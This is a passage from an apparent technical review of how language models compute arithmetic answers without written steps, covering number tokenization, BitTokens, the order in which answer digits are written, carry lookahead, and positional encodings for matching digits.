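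The digits inside that vector can be changed separately. To turn 423 into 453, Yan's method subtracts a direction that stands for a 2 in the tens place and adds one that stands for a 5. The right direction depends on the hundreds digit, so a direction learned from answers in the 400s usually fails on answers in the 700s unless a rotation adapts it. These edits are stronger evidence than a probe because they change what the model writes. They support the prediction that a model with three-digit tokens has all three digits ready before it writes anything.

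### Why small models failed where Llama 3 succeeded

Llama 3's 99% raises the question of why the tiny models did worse with whole-number tokens. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of about 300 million parameters on addition alone. In one experiment, the numbers and their sums went up to 999, and each was a single token. The task is the same as in Baeumel and colleagues' whole-number setup, but the model is almost ninety times larger.

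The extra size did not make learning reliable. Of two models trained with a standard method and differing only in their random starting values, one learned to solve new sums and the other did not. Yet with numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens, the models learned addition almost perfectly from every set of starting values tried.

It seems odd that longer numbers should be easier to learn. Fu and colleagues explain it by what each answer token has to be. When a sum has several tokens, each one follows the rule

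cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + γᵢ) mod 1000

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the matching groups in the two numbers and γᵢ is the carry, 0 or 1. In 1,700 + 2,800 the last groups add up to 1,500, so the model must write 500 and carry 1. To do this for every pair of groups, it has to learn that the tokens run in a cycle, with 000 following 999. When no sum goes above 999, nothing ever wraps around, so the model is under no such pressure and can settle on various other ways of fitting the examples.

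Fu and colleagues looked for the effect in the embeddings, the vectors that represent each input token. They trained probes to read a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 from these vectors. The remainder after division by 10 is the number's last digit. The probes were almost perfect on the models that had learned nine-digit addition and close to chance on those that had learned sums up to 999.

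They then compared two tokenizers on six-digit addition. A model with three-digit tokens learned the remainders, but a model whose tokens held up to six digits, so that most numbers became a single token, did not learn them at all.

This last result describes the structure of the embeddings, not how many sums each model got right. Token size may not be the only cause. Covering every six-digit number takes up to a million tokens, while three-digit groups need about a thousand, so each six-digit token appears far less often in training. The comparison also changed the input and the output together.

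Llama 3 could also learn what its number tokens contain from the ordinary text it trained on. Fu and colleagues probed eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in all of them, including Llama 3 8B. In further experiments, they traced this to the words around numbers and to other numbers nearby.

Knowledge of numbers gained from normal text helps a model learn addition. A model first trained on normal text learned to add much faster than one first trained on text in which every number had been replaced at random.

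Large output tokens therefore make addition harder to learn, but a model can still learn it with three-digit tokens. If it has already learned from text which digits its tokens contain, it can compute all three digits in one pass. Moderately sized models may still do worse with large tokens, as in Hugging Face's comparison, where single digits did better than three-digit groups even on three-digit arithmetic.

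### What comparisons between models leave out

If two models tokenize numbers differently, a gap between their arithmetic scores doesn't by itself show which one reasons better. Baeumel and colleagues checked how often researchers account for this. They searched the 2024 and 2025 proceedings of four language-processing conferences for titles with words such as "math" and "arithmetic", and kept 120 papers that test language models on numerical problems.

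Only 11 of the 120 papers mention how the models split numbers, and none of the 11 treats it as part of the task the model has to perform. Another 83 (69%) compare models that give each digit its own token with models that put several digits in one token, without noting the difference. Of the remaining 26, 20 use only one kind of model and 6 include a model whose tokenizer is not public.

Baeumel and colleagues do not claim that tokenization changed the conclusions of those 83 papers. Its effect could be negligible in some and decisive in others, and readers can't tell which without the information. The effect is probably smaller where the models write out their steps. The survey is also limited because it relied on keywords in titles and the researchers' own labelling.

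The same problem can arise within one family of models. Llama 2 used single-digit tokens and Llama 3 uses multi-digit ones. Microsoft made the same change between Phi-3 and Phi-4. If silent arithmetic gets better or worse from one version to the next, the tokenizer may be part of the reason.

### Whole numbers in a single token

No vocabulary can hold a separate token for every number, but a model can use one special number token and attach a vector that encodes the value. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) proposes such an encoding, called BitTokens. BitTokens are the extreme case of a large output token, because the model must produce the entire number in one pass.

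BitTokens use the 64-bit format in which computers commonly store decimal numbers. The format writes a value as

v = (−1)ˢ × (1 + f) × 2^(E − 1023)

where s is one bit for the sign, E is an 11-bit exponent and f is a fraction stored in 52 bits. For example, 6.5 = 1.625 × 2², so s = 0, E = 1025 and f = 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary.

On the input side, each bit sets one dimension of the vector to −1 or 1. The encoding also includes the bits of the reciprocal, here 1/6.5, because this lets the model divide by multiplying. The model then adds the result to the learned embedding of the number token. When the model predicts the number token, a small extra layer uses the final vector to predict whether each of the 64 bits is 0 or 1. One pass outputs 64 bits, compared with about 10 for a three-digit token and 3.3 for a single digit.

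BitTokens produce the whole number at once, but each bit has its own loss. They therefore combine a very heavy load per pass with very detailed feedback, which have opposite effects in Baeumel and colleagues' argument. The loss doesn't always reflect how close an answer is. If the right answer is 7 (0111 in binary), then 3 (0011) has one wrong bit and 8 (1000) has four, so the closer number gets the larger loss. Kreitner and colleagues found that their models could handle this.

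They tested the encoding in a six-layer model with 117 million parameters, which learned three arithmetic tasks, three comparison tasks and ordinary text together. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits. These are the shares of answers that were exactly right:

| Task | Three-digit tokens | Single digits | BitTokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 92.6% | 96.2% | 97.7% |
| Multiplication | 29.0% | 78.4% | 97.8% |
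| Division | 37.9% | 51.4% | 98.2% |

Answers took two output tokens on average with BitTokens and 15 to 18 with single-digit tokens. GPT-5 also got 97.8% of such multiplications right at its highest reasoning setting, but it generated about 8,700 tokens for each one. With minimal reasoning, it used 21 tokens and got 14.2% right. The small model had the large advantage of training on 30 million examples of each task, but its results show that six layers can multiply long numbers in one pass if the encoding and training suit the task.

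BitTokens did worse than single-digit tokens at multiplication and division when trained without a curriculum that moved from easy problems to harder ones, and its division accuracy dropped sharply without the reciprocal.

Other ways of putting a number in one token did much worse. xVal, which scales a single learned vector by the size of the number, got 0.2% of additions exactly right. FoNE represents a number as a set of angles, so adding two numbers amounts to adding their angles, but multiplication has no such shortcut. It scored 76.7% on addition and 16.4% on multiplication. Predicting accuracy therefore requires knowing how a token represents information as well as how much it carries.

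BitTokens do worse than single digits on tasks that take several steps. Kreitner and colleagues trained separate models to find the mean of two to five numbers and scored them by roughly the share of the 15 significant digits they got right before the first error. Single digits scored 96.5%, three-digit tokens 97.6% and BitTokens 53.4%. No format did well on standard deviations or on powers and roots, but BitTokens still trailed single digits, scoring 35% against 42% on the former and 39% against 45% on the latter.

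The likely reason is that single-digit output gives the model more passes. To find a mean, the model has to add up the list and then divide. With BitTokens, it must do both in one pass through its six layers. With single digits, it runs through the six layers again for each digit, and the digits it has already written narrow down what is left to compute, as in long division.

The errors fit this explanation. BitTokens did well on lists such as 5231.41, 5231.67 and 5231.92, where the numbers start with the same digits and only the ends need averaging. Accuracy fell sharply on lists such as 0.0041, 52.31 and 8417.9, and further training on the harder lists helped little.

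Dutulescu and colleagues keep the separate digits and add the number's value alongside them. They put a special token before each number, so that 14 becomes the special token followed by 1 and 4, and a small network computes that token's embedding from the value 14. When the model is writing an answer, it doesn't yet have the value, so it estimates it from its own final vector. This estimate goes directly into the next pass, whereas results from the top layers usually return only as text. The special token also gives the model an extra pass before the first digit.

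The gains were modest when Dutulescu and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 design on a range of number tasks with up to seven digits. The share of exact answers rose from 68.7% to 72.4% overall, from 24.5% to 36.7% on multiplication and from 66.0% to 68.2% on addition. They also tested an older method, in which the model first writes how many digits the answer will have. That method scored only 63.3% overall but 54.5% on multiplication. The digit count is a very short piece of written reasoning that the model can read while it writes the answer.

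## Checking which digit is written first

Language models normally write a sum with the highest digit first, so they have to work out the hardest carries in the first pass. Writing the units digit first avoids this, but the main experiments disagree on how much it helps in practice.

### Two different functions to learn

Take two three-digit numbers. The hundreds digit of their sum is

s₂ = (a₂ + b₂ + c₂) mod 10, where c₂ = 1 if A′ + B′ ≥ 100, and 0 otherwise.

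Here a₂ and b₂ are the hundreds digits, and A′ and B′ are the two-digit numbers left after removing them. In 457 + 346, 57 and 46 add to 103, so c₂ = 1 and the hundreds digit of the sum is 8. The function takes six digits, so it has a million possible inputs, and that count grows with every digit added to the numbers.

Written from the units upward, every digit follows the school rule:

sᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ) mod 10

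The inputs are two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 200 combinations, however long the numbers are.

The idea of training transformers on reversed sums comes mainly from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*. They prove that any method that writes the highest digit first needs every digit of both numbers before it writes anything. For example, 999 + 000 is 0999, written with a leading zero. Changing any zero in 000 to a 1 changes the first digit of the sum from 0 to 1, as in 999 + 010 = 1009. A method that ignored the changed digit would write the same first digit for both sums and get one of them wrong.

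The proof is about what information the first digit needs, and it doesn't show that a transformer can't compute that digit. Attention gives each pass access to the whole problem, and Quirke and colleagues' small models did learn to follow long carries in one pass. Lee and colleagues expected that the larger function would be harder to learn.

"Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers" compared the two digit orders by training a six-layer, 10.6-million-parameter model from scratch on sums of numbers up to 999. Each character was one token. When the model wrote the highest digit of the answer first, its accuracy levelled off a little above 85%, even with 10,000 training examples. When it wrote the lowest digit first, it went from failing to adding perfectly somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 examples.

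As sums grew from five to seven to ten digits, models that wrote the highest digit first needed more and more examples, while models that wrote the lowest digit first needed about the same number. A model that could already add numbers of a given length in this reversed order needed between 1,000 and 5,000 examples to learn sums one digit longer.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned the functions described above. They replaced the first two digits of an answer with wrong ones and let the model write the third. The reversed model's digit was right 81% of the time and never off by more than one. It was evidently still adding the right column and getting only the carry wrong, as you'd expect if it reads the carry from the previous digit. The other model's third digit was the units digit, which needs no carry, but it was right only 50% of the time. That model relied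 on the digits it had already written, even where the task doesn't require them.

### How much of the gap came from dollar signs

The two formats in this comparison differed in more than digit order. The reversed sums had a dollar sign at each end, as in $128+367=594$, and the ordinary sums did not. In an appendix to the paper, adding dollar signs alone raised accuracy on the ordinary sums from 88.17% to 97.76% with 10,000 examples. Padding the numbers with zeros to a fixed length had almost the same effect, at 97.74%.

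The reversed order scored 99.97%, so at this amount of data, the dollar signs accounted for most of the 12-point gap and the order for only about two points. Lee and colleagues report that the reversed order still needs less data when both formats have dollar signs.

The effect probably comes from how the training text was cut up. The model trained on a long stream of sums, so a stretch of text could begin in the middle of a number. If it begins with 28+367, the first number may be 28 or the end of 128. A dollar sign or a fixed length shows that the number is complete. Another sum in front of the problem also shows this, and it helped just as much. In a model trained on five kinds of arithmetic, one or more worked examples raised addition accuracy from 88% to about 97%, even when the examples were square roots. In a model trained only on addition, examples with wrong answers worked nearly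 as well as correct ones.

The plateau at 85% is therefore a poor measure of how much writing the highest digit first hurts accuracy. The growing number of training examples needed for longer numbers is better evidence, because the effect of a missing start marker doesn't obviously get worse with length. But Lee and colleagues used the ordinary format without dollar signs in those experiments too, so the results still mix the two effects.

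### What reversal did to pretrained models

A model pretrained on billions of ordinary numbers has to learn a new digit order to write them backwards. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-3 on either 1,000 sums or 1,000 subtractions, with spaces between the digits so that each was a separate token.

| Model | Addition, highest first | Addition, lowest first | Subtraction, highest first | Subtraction, lowest first |
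|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci (largest) | 34% | 80.9% | 84.8% | 66.0% |
| Curie | 1.4% | 12.3% | 24.1% | 6% |
| Ada (smallest) | 0.3% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 2.6% |

Reversing the digit order helped all three models with addition and hurt all three with subtraction. Lee and colleagues suggest that subtraction got worse because the models had to unlearn the usual order. That may be part of the reason, but the same difficulty should have affected addition.

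Subtraction also has its own difficulty, which the paper doesn't discuss in connection with these results. When answers can be negative, the units digit of the answer depends on more than the units digits of the problem. Those are 8 and 7 in both 428 − 367 = 61 and 128 − 367 = −239, but the first answer ends in 1 and the second in 9. The model has to determine which number is larger before it can write the units digit, and that usually depends on the highest digits. The subtraction problems used the same pairs of numbers as the sums, so many of the answers were negative. This can't be the whole explanation either, since small models trained from scratch did gain from reversal in subtraction.

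Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) later found no such harm in *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction*, where they fine-tuned a pretrained Qwen-Math model on five kinds of problem. On three-digit addition, the model scored 99.3% with the highest digit first and 99.8% with the lowest first. So for a model already good at arithmetic, the order made hardly any difference to sums of this size.

In the GPT-3 experiment, answering directly in either digit order was much less accurate than writing out the working first. When Davinci learned to write out each column and carry before the answer, it got 99.5% of both the additions and the subtractions right.

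### Looking one digit ahead

Most deployed models write the highest digit first, so knowing which sums they get wrong would be useful. *The Lookahead Limitation*, by Baeumel and colleagues, proposes that models estimate the carry from only the next column to the right.

Let tᵢ₋₁ be the sum of the digits in the column to the right. The carry from that column depends partly on the carry it receives, which the model doesn't know. That incoming carry is at least 0 and at most c_max, which is ⌊9k / 10⌋ when adding k numbers. This gives two estimates of the carry:

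cᵢ = ⌊tᵢ₋₁ / 10⌋ or cᵢ = ⌊(tᵢ₋₁ + c_max) / 10⌋

If the two agree, the carry is certain. Otherwise the model has to guess, and in this account it picks one at random.

For two numbers, c_max is 1. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 4 + 9 = 13, and the two estimates are ⌊13/10⌋ = 1 and ⌊14/10⌋ = 1. They agree, so the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which matches the actual sum, 440.

In 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 4 + 5 = 9. The estimated carry into the hundreds is ⌊9/10⌋ = 0 without a carry from the units and ⌊10/10⌋ = 1 with one, so the first digit could be 3 or 4. The sum is 402 because 7 + 5 in the units carries into the tens, which then carry into the hundreds. A model that looks only at the tens to estimate the carry has a 50% chance of getting the first digit right.

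To predict overall accuracy, Baeumel and colleagues count the possible sums of a column. Two digits can add up to anything from 0 to 18, which is 19 values, and only 9 is ambiguous:

(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 = 97.4%

With four numbers, the incoming carry can be as large as 3, so a column is ambiguous if it adds up to 7, 8 or 9, or to the same values plus 10 or 20. That is 9 of the 37 possible sums:

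(28 × 1 + 9 × 0.5) / 37 = 87.8%

They compared these predictions with two models that use single-digit tokens, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The table shows how often the first digit of the answer was right when the prompt included one solved example.

| Numbers added | Predicted | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 93.8% | 96.5% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 81.4% | 90.7% |
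| 5 | 82.6% | 70.8% | 83.9% |

The near-exact match for two numbers depends on treating all 19 column sums as equally likely. With random digits, a tenth of all columns add up to 9, which lowers the prediction to 95%. The same correction for four numbers gives 85%. Both models did better than 95% on two numbers, so they must have used slightly more information than the heuristic does.

A more direct test used five sets of 100 sums, each set with a different pattern of carries. The figures again show how often the first digit was right, this time without a solved example.

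| What happens in the sum | Example | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 100% |
| Units carry, but the carry stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens carry on their own | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens add up to 9, and a carry from the units passes through | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 81% |
| Tens add up to 9, with no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 86% |

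This is the best evidence for the heuristic. The models failed only where the tens digits add up to 9, sometimes missing a carry and sometimes adding one that wasn't needed. Nothing carries in the last row, so it's an easy sum by the school method, but the models often added a carry anyway.

Still, the models got 71% to 86% of the ambiguous sums right, compared with 50% for random guessing, so they seem to get some weak information from the units. That also fits the overall score better. If a tenth of sums are ambiguous, a model that gets about 80% of those and all of the others right scores 98%, which is what Gemma scored with one solved example.

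Models with three-digit tokens have the same weakness at the boundary between tokens. Llama 3 8B got the first digit right in all the sums where the tens add up to 9, because it has to compute the whole three-digit answer in one pass anyway. Baeumel and colleagues then gave it six-digit sums, which it answers in two tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the hundreds add up to 9, so the last digit of the first token depends on whether the tens carry. Accuracy on that digit fell sharply in such sums, but not in sums where the hundreds added up to 10 or more without a carry from the tens. To work out the carry into a token, Llama 3 apparently uses only the next digit position, not the whole next token.

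The heuristic explains much less about longer lists of numbers. With four numbers and one solved example, Mistral got the units digit right only 66% of the time and Gemma 73%. Nothing carries into the units, so limited lookahead can't explain these errors. Both models got the first digit right more often than the units digit. Baeumel and colleagues didn't test larger models and leave open whether those look further ahead.

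### The case against the reversed order

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained a model of almost the same design and size as Lee's to add four numbers from 0 to 999, and tracked the error in each digit of the answer during training. The model did not learn the lowest digit first, and writing that digit first did not speed up learning, although we would expect both effects if the lowest digit is the easiest.

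The model learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, tens and units, whether it wrote the answer starting from the highest digit or the lowest. It learned faster overall when it wrote the highest digit first.

The pattern held with other shuffled orders of the answer digits, with the problem's digits reversed, with different random starting values, in models of up to 100 million parameters, and in a pretrained model with a billion parameters fine-tuned on the task. With two other positional encodings, models that wrote the units digit first had learned the other three digits but not the units after two million training steps.

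During training, the models behaved as if they were refining an estimate. Their answers could be off by several hundred at first, but most were within 100 of the right total around step 10,000 and within about 20 around step 60,000. So a model can be close to the right total long before it gets the last digit right. Mistral's and Gemma's trouble with the units digit in four-number sums looks similar, though nobody has tracked how those two models learned to add.

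Zhao and colleagues call this kind of learning "shattered compositionality". A model learns the parts of a skill all at once, or in a different order from the one a person would use to combine them, so the parts can interfere with each other.

### Why the highest digit might come first

Their explanation uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are independent.

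Knowing the hundreds digit of the first of the four numbers helps you predict the thousands digit of the answer, since a 9, for example, makes a large total more likely. Knowing only that number's units digit doesn't help you predict the units digit of the answer, because the other three numbers are random and every final digit remains equally likely. Zhao and colleagues prove that the same holds for the hundreds and tens digits. At the start of training, then, the thousands digit is the only one that a model can begin to predict from a single digit of the problem.

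The lower digits become easier to learn once the model has learned something about carries. In the simplest case, where two numbers are added and one has 7 as its units digit, the answer ends in a digit from 0 to 6 if the column carries and in 7, 8 or 9 if it doesn't. So a single digit tells you something about the answer, provided you already know the carry. On this account, the model first learns the thousands digit, and in doing so learns about carries from the hundreds. That makes the hundreds digit learnable, and so on down to the units.

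Zhao and colleagues tracked how much information the model's predictions shared with the problem's digits during training. For each answer digit, the shared information rose to the level found in the data at about the same time as the errors in that digit fell. This fits the explanation, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show that the model represents carries internally.

A stronger test interferes with the chain. They replaced one digit of every answer in the training data with a random one and checked whether the model could still learn the others. These are the results when the model wrote the lowest digit first:

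| Digit replaced | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Thousands | None of the other digits |
| Hundreds | The units not at all, and the tens with more than 20% errors |
| Tens | All the other digits |
| Units | All the other digits |

In the first row, the model writes the thousands digit last, so it can't read that digit while it writes the units. The thousands digit must therefore help indirectly, by shaping layers during training that the other digits also use.

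Random digits might also have disrupted training by adding noise. To check, Zhao and colleagues kept the correct answers but left the thousands digit out of the loss, so the model got no feedback on it. The error rate on the three lower digits stayed at about 90%, which is chance level, for all 800,000 steps.

The third row fits the explanation less well. If each digit depends on the one above it, a model that never learns the tens shouldn't learn the units, but this one did. It might have learned about carries from the units through their effect on the hundreds. The dependence was even weaker in the ordinary order, where replacing the hundreds digit only slowed learning. The tens took about 125,000 steps instead of 25,000, and the units took about 200,000 instead of 40,000.

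### Why the two experiments may disagree

The two studies used nearly identical models, so the difference in their results must come from the training data, the format or the measure of success.

| | Lee and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in each sum | Two | Four in the main experiments |
| Training examples | Up to 10,000 in the main comparison, with extra short sums and an even spread of carries | One million random sums |
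| Start of each problem | Marked only in the reversed format | Always the start of a new sequence |
| What they compared | Accuracy after training on a given number of examples | Errors in each digit during training |

Neither study swaps in the other's data, so what follows is inference.

The start marker explains part of the disagreement. Lee's ordinary format had a disadvantage unrelated to digit order, and neither format had that disadvantage in Zhao's experiment.

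The number of addends probably matters more. The units digit of the answer depends on one of 100 pairs of digits when adding two numbers, and on one of 10,000 combinations when adding four. Knowing only three of those four digits doesn't narrow down the units digit, yet a model that writes the lowest digit first has to start with it. The thousands digit of a four-number sum is much easier to estimate, because it can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3 and a rough idea of the total is usually enough.

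Yang and colleagues got similar results. They trained small GPT-style models from scratch on sums of two three-digit numbers, always written with the same number of digits so it was clear where each number began. When accuracy with the best digit order had levelled off, they stopped training. The reversed order had reached 99.99% accuracy and the ordinary order 85.09%. So models also learned to add two numbers faster in reversed order, even without Lee's difference in markers.

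But the number of addends can't be the whole explanation. When Zhao and colleagues repeated their experiments with two addends, the models still learned the highest digit first in both formats.

The mix of training examples is a third possible explanation. Lee's training set contained all 100 sums of two single digits, and 900 more with numbers of at most two digits. In 3 + 4 = 7, the units digit is the whole answer, so the model can learn to add one column by itself. In Zhao's data, nearly every sum included a three-digit number. If the units are hard to learn because the model must first learn the columns above them, short sums let it learn the units without those columns.

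Finally, "learns faster" can mean that a model needs fewer different examples with one digit order than another, which Lee measured, or fewer training steps when examples are plentiful, as in Zhao's comparison. The order that needs fewer examples doesn't necessarily need fewer steps.

### Searching for a better order

The digits of a four-digit answer can be written in 24 orders, and the best one may be neither the normal order nor its reverse. Yang and colleagues tried all 24 on six kinds of problem. The fully reversed order was best for adding two numbers, but a mixed order beat it on the other tasks, including multiplication.

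Trying every order quickly becomes impractical, so they also propose a shortcut. It calculates the mutual information between each answer digit and the whole problem, picks the digit with the most, adds it to the problem, and repeats until every digit has a place. This takes only a count over the training data. These are the average accuracies over the six tasks:

| Order | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
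| Highest digit first | 74.84% |
| Lowest digit first | 86.29% |
| Chosen by mutual information | 94.96% |
| Best order found by trying all of them | 97.33% |

Most of the method's lead over the reversed order comes from one task, working out how many chickens and rabbits there are from the number of heads and legs. Accuracy on this task was 45.04% with the reversed order and 89.48% with the method. Without it, the averages are 94.5% for the reversed order and 96.1% for the method. All these scores were taken when the best order had levelled off, so they partly measure how quickly the model learned each order, and a slower one might have caught up later.

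Mutual information favours low digits here and the highest in Zhao's analysis because the two measure different things. Zhao and colleagues measure what a single digit of the problem reveals about the answer, while Yang and colleagues measure what the whole problem reveals. Because the whole problem determines every digit of the answer, the mutual information for each digit equals that digit's entropy, a measure of how evenly its possible values are spread. The method therefore puts the most varied digits first.

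In the sum of two three-digit numbers, the thousands digit is always 0 or 1, so it holds at most one bit, while each of the other digits holds up to about 3.3 bits. The method therefore puts the thousands digit last. The other three digits are nearly tied, which would explain why the method missed the fully reversed order and scored 97.46% on addition instead of 99.99%. The method is a useful shortcut, but it doesn't account for carries.

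Another method compares how quickly a model learns different orders. Sato, Kawamoto and Kera (2025), in *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation*, train a small model for one or two rounds on answers written in many different orders, then check which order has the lowest loss, because models tend to learn easy patterns first. One short run can compare thousands of orders. For longer answers, the search first rearranges large blocks and then the tokens within each block.

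On six artificial tasks, searching for a good output order raised the share of fully correct answers from about 10% to nearly 100%. The search found good orders for answers of up to 13 tokens from a random start, and up to 40 tokens when it began with more sensible candidate orders. For multiplication, it found the lowest-first order on its own.

The six tasks show clearly when order matters. In one of them, the model keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

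yᵢ = max(xᵢ + yᵢ₋₁, 0)

If negative totals are replaced with 0, the inputs 4, −6 and 5 give running totals of 4, 0 and 5. In forward order, a model can compute each total from the previous total and one new input. In reverse order, it has to start with the final total, which depends on all the inputs. The remaining totals aren't much easier, because the steps can't always be undone. For example, a total of 0 after an input of −6 could have followed any total from 0 to 6. With 20 inputs, models got 99.6% of answers right in forward order and 5.6% in reverse.

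Carries lose information in a similar way. For example, 5 + 7 in the tens column produces a carry whether or not the units do. So a model that has written the hundreds digit and computed the carry from the tens still needs the units to work out the tens digit. A model that writes the units first and works upward doesn't have this problem.

Following the dependencies isn't always enough, though. Sato and colleagues also tested systems with several interacting variables, where many orders satisfy all the dependencies. Some of those orders were much easier to learn than others.

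### When writing the lowest digit first should help

Together, these experiments suggest a general rule, though no single one tests it. Reversal should help when the lowest digit depends on only a few digits of the problem, and each later digit needs only its own column and something the model can read from the digits it has just written. Adding two numbers fits this rule well, but subtraction with negative answers does not, because the sign depends on the highest digits. Adding four numbers fits in principle, but the units digit is so hard to learn that the advantage may disappear or even become a disadvantage.

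Random sums of two numbers rarely need more than one digit of lookahead, so reversing the digits helps much more when long carries are common.

Digit order should matter less for models with three-digit tokens, at least for short sums. The sum of two three-digit numbers is often a single token, in which case the model writes all its digits at once.

All the gains came from models trained on reversed answers, so they are no reason to expect that a model will do better if a user asks it to write a number backwards. If a model writes the digits in reverse and then copies them in the normal order, the reversed digits are a form of written reasoning, and the final number is no longer a silent answer.

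The five sets of sums from Baeumel and colleagues are a quick test for a model that writes the highest digit first. If the model gets sums like 252 + 163 right but often fails on 246 + 155 and 256 + 142, where the tens digits add up to 9, it is probably looking only one digit ahead. Testing a model with three-digit tokens requires longer numbers, such as 111,382 + 111,634, so that the column that adds up to 9 comes just after the end of a token.

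## Checking whether the model can match digits by position

A model has to find the matching digits of two numbers before it can add them. In the pass that writes the hundreds digit of a sum, for example, the model has to find the hundreds digit of each number, and the positions of those digits in the text change as the numbers get longer.

### Why the right digits keep moving

Suppose a model uses single-digit tokens and writes the highest digit first. Numbering the tokens from the left, with the plus and equals signs included, gives these positions:

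| | 457 + 346 = 803 | 45712 + 34621 = 80333 |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds digit of the first number | 1 | 3 |
| Hundreds digit of the second number | 5 | 9 |
| Last token before the answer's hundreds digit | 8 | 14 |
| Distance back to the two hundreds digits | 7 and 3 | 11 and 5 |

For two numbers of *n* digits and an answer of the same length, the distances are 2*n* + 1 and *n*. Both grow by one if the answer has an extra digit. A model that has learned to look 7 and 3 tokens back will add three-digit numbers correctly but read the wrong digits in five-digit ones.

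In attention, the model computes a vector called a query for the current position and a vector called a key for each position it can attend to. It scores each key against the query and takes the most information from the positions with the highest scores. Positional encodings differ in how a digit's position affects these scores.

A model can learn a separate rule for each number length it sees in training. Length generalization, or accuracy on numbers longer than any in training, tests whether the model has learned a rule that works for all lengths.

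### Learned absolute positions

The simplest position encoding learns a vector for each position in the text and adds it to the embedding of the token at that position. If no training text was longer than 50 tokens, the vector for position 51 was never trained. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) describes such encodings as undefined outside the training range.

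*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) shows the effect on a task much easier than addition. A two-layer model trained on sequences of up to 16 tokens had to output, at every position, the token three places back. With learned absolute positions, it got 37% of the tokens right in sequences of 48 tokens. It was accurate at the positions it had trained on but fell to chance beyond them.

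An obvious fix is to start the numbering at a random point in each training example, so that every vector gets some training. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, go further and draw positions from a continuous range, so that positions in longer inputs stay within the range used in training. They report better results on length generalization tasks. But familiar position values don't indicate which digits belong together. In the position coupling experiments below, a random starting point did not solve the problem for addition.

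### Rotary encoding

Most modern language models use rotary positional encoding, or RoPE, according to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026). It rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. For a key at position *m*, each pair of entries (k₁, k₂) becomes

(k₁ cos *m*θ − k₂ sin *m*θ, k₁ sin *m*θ + k₂ cos *m*θ)

where θ is a fixed angle that differs from pair to pair. A query at position *n* turns by *n*θ in the same way. When the model compares the two, only the difference between the angles matters, so the score depends on the distance *n* − *m* and not on where in the text the pair stands.

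Rotary encoding is well suited to looking back a fixed distance. In the three-places-back task, the model with rotary encoding still got every token right at length 48. When adding two numbers, however, the distance between matching digits changes with the length of the numbers. Longer numbers also produce distances, and therefore rotations, that did not occur in training.

Comparisons on other tasks had already suggested that rotary encoding works poorly on inputs longer than those in training. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) found that rotary encoding behaved more like absolute positions than like other relative encodings. T5's relative bias, which adds a learned amount to each attention score depending on the distance, did better in most cases. ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty that grows with distance, performed between the two.

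*Numeracy in Large Language Models* argues that ALiBi's distance penalty harms arithmetic because carries link the units digit to every higher digit. This argument applies best when the answer is written with the highest digit first. When the lowest digit comes first, the carry is always nearby, but the model still has to attend to distant digits to add them.

### No encoding at all

A model can also work without positional encoding, a setup usually called NoPE. A language model can still distinguish 457 from 754 this way because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The fifth token can attend to five tokens and the ninth to nine, and a model with several layers can work out positions from this difference. In the 2023 comparison, NoPE did as well as T5's relative bias or better.

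Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) prove in *Position Coupling* that one layer isn't enough to match digits by position without positional encoding. Such a model predicts the same next token for any two inputs that contain the same tokens in a different order and end with the same token. For example, it predicts the same next token for 457 + 346 = and 754 + 346 =, although the answers are 803 and 1100. Cho and colleagues calculated that the model can reach at most 6.2% accuracy on three-digit sums and 0.13% on five-digit sums.

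### FIRE

FIRE, short for Functional Interpolation for Relative Position Embeddings, adds an amount to each attention score, as T5's relative bias does. For a query at position *i* and a key at position *j*, the amount is

f( log(c(i − j) + 1) / log(c · max(i, L) + 1) )

where f is a small neural network and c and L are learned numbers. The fraction compares the distance with the query's own position. Because *i* − *j* is never greater than *i*, the fraction always lies between 0 and 1, and even a very long input gives f values in the range it has trained on.

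*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) combined FIRE with randomized positions, reversed digits and index hints, which are letters written into the text to mark matching digits, as in a6b7c5 + a1b6c3. After training on sums of up to 40 digits, the best model got at least 98% of 100-digit sums right. But accuracy depended heavily on the random initial weights and the order of the training data, and some models were nearly perfect at 100 digits while others got nothing right at 90.

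Index hints also make silent calculation harder to assess, because the model has to write the letters in its answer, which doubles the number of tokens and therefore the number of passes. The next two methods put the same information into the positional encoding, so they don't lengthen the answer.

### Numbering digits by their place in the number

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, introduced Abacus embeddings, which restart the numbering at the beginning of each number. They write every number with its lowest digit first, so the units digit always gets position 1, the tens digit position 2, and so on. In this format, 653 + 49 = 702 looks like this:

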